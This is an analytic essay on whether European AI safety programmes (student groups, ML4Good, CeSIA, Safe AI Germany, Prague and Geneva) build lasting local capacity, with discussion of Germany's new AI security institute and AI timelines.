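Some turnover is part of these groups' purpose. If a student learns about AI safety, runs a course for a year and then gets a job in the field, the group hasn't failed just because it has to find another leader. The argument is stronger for people who expect advanced AI within a few years, because on that view an able researcher has little time to contribute and may do more good in a laboratory than by organising activities for beginners.

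Jelle Donders founded student groups in Eindhoven and Tilburg. According to Foresight Institute's *Jelle Donders*, he now works on preparing the Dutch government for advanced AI and hopes to see a national AI security institute. The AISafety.com directory still rated both groups as active this spring. On this evidence, his move looks like a success, because the policy work gained somebody and students in both cities can still join a group.

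Gáspár's case is harder to classify. He moved from one field-building job to another, and the new one is in a movement with wider aims and a country that already has Europe's largest hub. He may well achieve more there. Whether ENAIS lost much depends on how far its work outside the courses has continued, which outsiders can't easily see.

A lapse does harm even when the departing leader does something more valuable. Groningen's course has taught more than 100 people in three and a half years, or roughly 30 a year. If a group of that size stopped for 20 months, as Pennsylvania's did, about 50 people would miss the course. Some would find another one online, and most would never have worked in AI safety anyway, but a few might have, and one might have been the next leader. According to the guide for university groups, finding a successor is also much easier than reviving a group later.

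A group seldom has to lose continuity when its leader takes a new job. The leader can write down how the group works and spend a term alongside a successor, which takes far less time than running the group for another year. To tell a good departure from a bad one, a funder could ask where the organiser went, whether the group helped them get there, and whether the next course started on time under somebody else. A founder who joins a safety team after training a replacement has done well. If the founder takes an unrelated job because the grant ran out, and the mailing list disappears too, the field has lost both an organiser and a group.

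## Do the programmes build lasting capacity where they operate?

A group can find a new leader every year and still have no paid staff, no standing at the university and no more members than when it began, so lasting local capacity also requires paid posts and teaching that continue. Paris has gained the most by this standard. Prague has a small research group at its university, Germany has a national organisation less than a year old, and Geneva has almost nothing left of the fellowship it once hosted.

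### Five tests

Outsiders can check much of this from staff lists, course catalogues and grant records. Five tests cover the main things a programme might leave behind:

1. Three years after it started, the programme or an organisation that grew out of it pays somebody full-time to work there.
2. The organisation still runs its main activity a year after its founder left.
3. A university teaches the subject for credit, and could continue if the founder stopped teaching.
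4. A local research group raises its own money.
5. People who took the course in earlier years now teach newcomers.

The time limits are arbitrary, though three years is longer than most first grants last. A place can also pass a test because of the work of a professor or a minister rather than the programme.

| Test | Paris | Germany | Prague | Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid posts after three years | Yes | Safe AI Germany is too new | Probably | None known |
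| Organisation outlives its founder | Untested at CeSIA | Safe AI Germany is too new | Untested | Organisation moved to London |
| University course for credit | Yes, but the founder still leads it | Yes, but independent of the programmes | None known | None known |
| Research group with its own money | Yes | Yes, but independent of the programmes | Yes, at least at first | None known |
| Alumni teach newcomers | Yes | Beginning to | A few | None known |

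### Paris: one founder, several organisations

Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie led the AI safety unit at EffiSciences from 2022 to 2024. While there, he founded ML4Good and began teaching at two of the écoles normales supérieures. EffiSciences set up CeSIA in May 2024, according to the centre's fundraising page on Manifund, and Ségerie became its executive director. According to his CV (2026), the centre has a team of seven, which works on French policy, the EU AI Act and a campaign for international "red lines" that AI should never cross.

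The university course may be the most durable part. In *Announcing CeSIA*, the centre described its courses at the two schools as the first accredited AI safety courses in France, and said it was turning them into a textbook, which became the AI Safety Atlas. About 100 students a year take the course for credit, so, unlike a student group, the organisers don't have to recruit from scratch each autumn. But Ségerie is still the head teacher after four years, and nobody knows whether the schools would appoint someone else if he stopped. The textbook should at least make the course easier for a successor to teach.

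AI Safety Atlas counts roughly 700 students a year who use the book and attributes this to organic adoption. About half are at ML4Good, which Ségerie founded, or at the two Paris schools where he teaches the course. Most of the others come through AIS Collab, and 30 to 50 are in each cohort at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. AIS Collab and the Vancouver course are better evidence that people would still use the book if he moved on.

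CeSIA also does research. Its co-founder Alexandre Variengien leads BELLS, a project that tests the safeguards meant to stop people misusing language models, according to his OECD profile. From 2026 to 2028, CeSIA and three other organisations are evaluating the risk of harmful manipulation by AI for the EU AI Office. Ségerie doesn't give the value of the contract, but a customer that needs the results is a useful addition to donors, who may change their priorities from year to year.

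It is harder to say how much of this the bootcamps caused. The same people built ML4Good and CeSIA, so CeSIA might well have existed without the camps. The camps probably helped it find staff, since ML4Good lists CeSIA among its alumni's employers, but neither organisation says how many of the seven attended a camp. Ségerie also claims that "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through the two organisations, but he gives no breakdown. If ML4Good has about 500 alumni, even 200 such moves would be a very high success rate.

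Public policy also helped. France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, which gave CeSIA, then a nine-month-old centre in Paris, an audience of ministers and well-known researchers. The centre co-organised a symposium there, and Ségerie counts 11 citations of its work in the summit's final consultation report. AI Safety Atlas also lists one bootcamp funded by Erasmus+, the EU's education and exchange programme. The results in France may have depended partly on having both a summit and an energetic founder whose organisation was ready to use it.

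### Germany: a national organisation and a state institute

Jessica Pu Wang started Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) in January 2026 to connect local groups that had no national organisation. She had already worked with ML4Good and AIS Collab, according to Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang*. Her technical lead, Manon Kempermann, had founded the student group AI Safety Saarland, and SAIGE adapted that group's research incubator for the whole country. SAIGE therefore drew on both experience and a working model from earlier programmes. Wang also credits a friend, Callum Hinchcliffe, as the reason she works on AI safety, so personal contact mattered too.

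The incubator runs online for three months and follows German semester dates, which courses designed for other countries often ignore. Participants get basic training and work on a project with a mentor, according to *Incubator (Spring 2026)*. Wang's launch post, *Safe AI Germany (SAIGE)*, reports that 69 people applied to mentor projects in the first round and SAIGE accepted 22. That is encouraging for an unfunded programme, since finding supervisors is usually the hard part. SAIGE doesn't seem to have published how many participants finished or what they produced.

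Wang was paying for SAIGE herself when she wrote the post. She was its only full-time worker for six months, until Johannes Koch joined. On her fundraising page, Manifund's *Safe AI Germany (SAIGE)*, she lists her burnout as a risk that could stop the project before it can support itself. She also worries that graduates may not be good enough for the leading organisations and that, if so, they would return to ordinary technology jobs and the money would have achieved almost nothing.

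Her third worry is that German engineers, who tend to associate the word *Sicherheit* with industrial safety standards or data protection, could mistake AI safety for compliance work. She plans to describe the problems in terms they already use, such as reliability engineering and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification).

SAIGE's definition of success does little to ensure that it builds capacity in Germany. Either a MATS fellowship or an unpaid talk counts, so SAIGE could meet its target by sending every graduate to Berkeley or by keeping them all in Germany as occasional volunteers. To know whether it was building local capacity, SAIGE would need to separately count graduates in paid AI safety work in Germany.

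Wang also organised the 2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day, which the Foresight Institute agreed to co-host. Before the event, she wrote in her Manifund pitch that she expected about 230 people for talks, workshops, a display of incubator projects and a panel on Europe's AI security institutes. She hoped the day would build trust between researchers and policymakers and introduce newcomers to employers. There seems to be no public account of its results. A first event can show that people are interested, but new collaborations or hires would be better evidence of lasting capacity.

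The larger change in Germany came from the government, whose National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute to study the abilities and risks of advanced AI. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) connects the decision with a commitment Germany made in Seoul in 2024. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) adds that the issue drew wider attention when Germans began debating whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model against the financial system.

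Seven academics, most of them at German research centres, had already written a detailed concept for such an institute, according to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*. There is no sign that bootcamps or student groups much influenced the decision, and SAIGE was only five months old at the time. The programmes might still supply some of the institute's staff.

### Prague and Geneva

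Prague's capacity is small but has lasted longer than the fellowship that used to be held there. Charles University's page *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists six people who contribute to AI safety research, coordinated by Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group. Philanthropists, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, initially funded the group. The page doesn't show who funds it now or how many of the six work there full-time.

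The Prague group carried on after PIBBSS took its fellows to London in 2024. The group had hired some former fellows, so the fellowship contributed to it, but it evidently didn't need a fellowship nearby to continue. New programmes such as AFFINE keep coming to the area, and each gives the group a chance to meet possible recruits. Much of this still depends on Kulveit, and Prague seems to have no regular university course on AI safety that could continue without him.

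Much less capacity remains in Geneva. CHERI moved to London, where it still runs its fellowship as Pivotal Research, but it seems to have left no job, course or research group in Geneva that would have given former fellows a reason to return. The AISafety.com directory lists student groups in Lausanne and Zürich but none in Geneva.

Interest in Switzerland has grown since. A 2025 event in Zürich drew more than 200 participants and 20 organisations, according to *Save the date* (2026). Its organisers planned a larger version at ETH, the city's technical university, for 7 and 8 November 2026. They name four organisations from the first event, all British or American: the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Palisade Research. A careers event like this helps Swiss students, but it may also make it easier for them to leave the country.

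### The case for leaving

Safety research is useful far from where it is done. If a researcher from Lyon goes to California and finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, every developer can use it, and people in Lyon benefit as much as people in Berkeley. On this view, the field should send newcomers wherever they will learn fastest. For technical research that usually means a hub, because senior researchers are scarce and most of them work there. Keeping a talented beginner in a city with no good supervisor maintains the number of local researchers but slows the research.

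People who leave can also help from abroad. Tilman Räuker, co-director of Pivotal Research, is a mentor in SAIGE's incubator. He spoke at its first in-person event in Berlin, which 85 people attended, according to SAIGE's *Talent Needs in AI Safety*. Joschka Braun of MATS also volunteered as a speaker and mentor. Wang worked for Epoch AI, an international research group, before she founded SAIGE. A German student probably gains more from an hour with Räuker than from one with someone who stayed in Germany but never found a research job.

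These examples are biased, though, because they include only people who kept in touch. Nobody has counted those who left and lost touch. A programme could count them by asking its alumni abroad whether they had taught, supervised or hired anyone from home in the past year.

### The case for staying

Many people who might join the field would never have moved to a hub. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, a MATS researcher who offered to mentor for SAIGE, wrote on Manifund that Germany's lack of infrastructure drives some people abroad, while many others take different work near home or never hear of AI safety. An engineer with children in Stuttgart, for example, would probably work at a car company if there were no local AI safety job. A national organisation can reach people like this without taking anyone away from the hubs.

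Some of the work also has to happen locally, so an alumnus in London can advise on it but can't do it. A lecturer in Paris can introduce 100 students to the subject every year, which a researcher in Berkeley can't easily do. Regulators need people who know their law, speak their language and will still be there when a developer appeals against a decision. Universities need permanent staff to supervise theses.

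European governments have another reason to want their own experts, because a government with nobody able to test a model has little to offer a developer in return for early access. CERTAIN notes that Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release of Claude Mythos. *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, in The Decoder, reported that the EU was still trying in June 2026 to get access to the most advanced models for security testing. Britain's close ties with the United States may have helped it as much as its technical staff did.

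The two arguments mostly apply to different people. A technical beginner with an offer of good supervision in London and nothing similar at home should probably go. Someone who wants to teach, advise a ministry or enforce the AI Act can do more by staying, even if the job looks less impressive on a programme's website. The arguments conflict mainly over the few people who could do either, especially those who also run the local programme. Kempermann, for instance, was leading the incubator while writing a thesis on how to provoke misbehaviour in AI agents.

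### Do the new public employers change the odds?

So far, the programmes have helped experienced people more than beginners. The AI Office's contract posts can last long enough for someone to settle in Brussels, but few people could get one straight after a bootcamp.

The German institute currently offers newcomers even less. It began work in Berlin on 31 August 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, with two existing agencies as its core. The BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, deals with attacks and misuse. The Federal Network Agency deals with unintended failures; dpa-AFX's examples are a driverless car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical system that misses a tumour. Somebody trained to look for deception in language models might not fit either agency's remit.

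The institute's scope could widen. Pralle and colleagues report proposals that it also study chemical and biological threats and loss of control. The digital ministry mentioned loss of control when it announced the launch, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). That work would be much closer to what ML4Good and SAIGE teach.

Money matters just as much. Bitkom, the German digital industry's lobby group, is asking for at least €100 million for the institute's first two years and salaries above the normal public scale. If half of that money went on staff who cost €120,000 a year each, the institute could employ about 200 people, more than the AI Office had this summer. But the government has no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts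 AISI* (2026). Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of a state-owned limited company, partly because it could give the institute more freedom over pay.

Its permanent location is also undecided. Wählisch reports that Munich, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing with Berlin. If the government chose Saarbrücken, members of the student group there could apply for public AI safety jobs without leaving the city, but they would gain little if the jobs were in Munich.

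Contracts with outside organisations may help newcomers sooner than government jobs. CeSIA can decide whom to employ on its work for the AI Office, so applicants don't have to go through EU staff selection. The same contract can pay for a senior researcher and an assistant who learns on the job. If the German institute also buys some of its testing from universities and nonprofits, it could support jobs in several cities, wherever its headquarters end up.

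### Is there enough time?

A doctorate takes years, and a new research group may need several more before it trains anyone else. That could be too slow if AI advances rapidly. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* reports that in November 2023 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median estimate of 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. By January 2025 she had found that progress on tasks lasting several hours was almost twice as fast as she had expected.

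Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast in the same guide bears on the first of the five tests. He gave the milestone a 19% chance of arriving in 2026, 12% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. He also gave 19% to 2025, when it did not arrive. Removing that year and scaling up the others leaves a 46% chance that it arrives by the end of 2028, just before SAIGE turns three. If it does not arrive in 2026 either, the chance falls to 29%. This assumes he would keep the same odds for the later years, which he may not, given how much AI has improved since. Either way, an organisation founded today has a substantial risk of running out of time.

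Junior researchers could be affected well before then. They often start by coding and running experiments and summarising the literature, which AI systems can increasingly do. MATS already thinks that AI tools are raising the standard for new hires. If senior researchers can get the same help from AI, programmes that train junior researchers are preparing them for jobs that may disappear. It also becomes unclear where the next senior researchers will come from, since today's senior researchers learned by doing junior work.

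One reply is that some institutions can start quickly. Pralle and colleagues report that, according to a ministry spokesperson, the core of the German institute was already operating in early August, two months after the decision. SAIGE recruited volunteers and launched its incubator within about two months. These were only beginnings, and the institute relied on two large existing agencies, while SAIGE relied on the Saarland group's existing programme. But that reliance is also an argument for having built the agencies and the programme earlier.

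A better reply is that governments will still need people to judge the results. Suppose a company's AI system runs 1,000 safety tests overnight on the company's new model. A regulator can't simply accept the system's report, because a flaw shared by both models could hide a problem. Somebody independent has to decide which tests matter, look for what they missed and tell the company whether it may release the model. This is a stronger argument for recruiting experienced engineers and officials, as ML4Good now tries to do, than for training large numbers of junior researchers.

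The guide gives reasons for organisers to keep their groups going, even though its author expects short timelines. Timelines could turn out longer, and a small group need not take much time to run. A group could also support students who are frightened by the speed of change, or argue for regulation after a serious accident.

The objection gives funders a good reason to prefer projects that will be useful within two years, such as short courses for professionals and research contracts with public bodies, but not to stop supporting university teaching. With 2025 excluded, Kokotajlo's early forecast gives about a 30% chance that the milestone comes after 2035 or never. In that case, students who start a degree this autumn could have a decade or more of useful work ahead of them, and most continental universities still have nobody to teach the subject.
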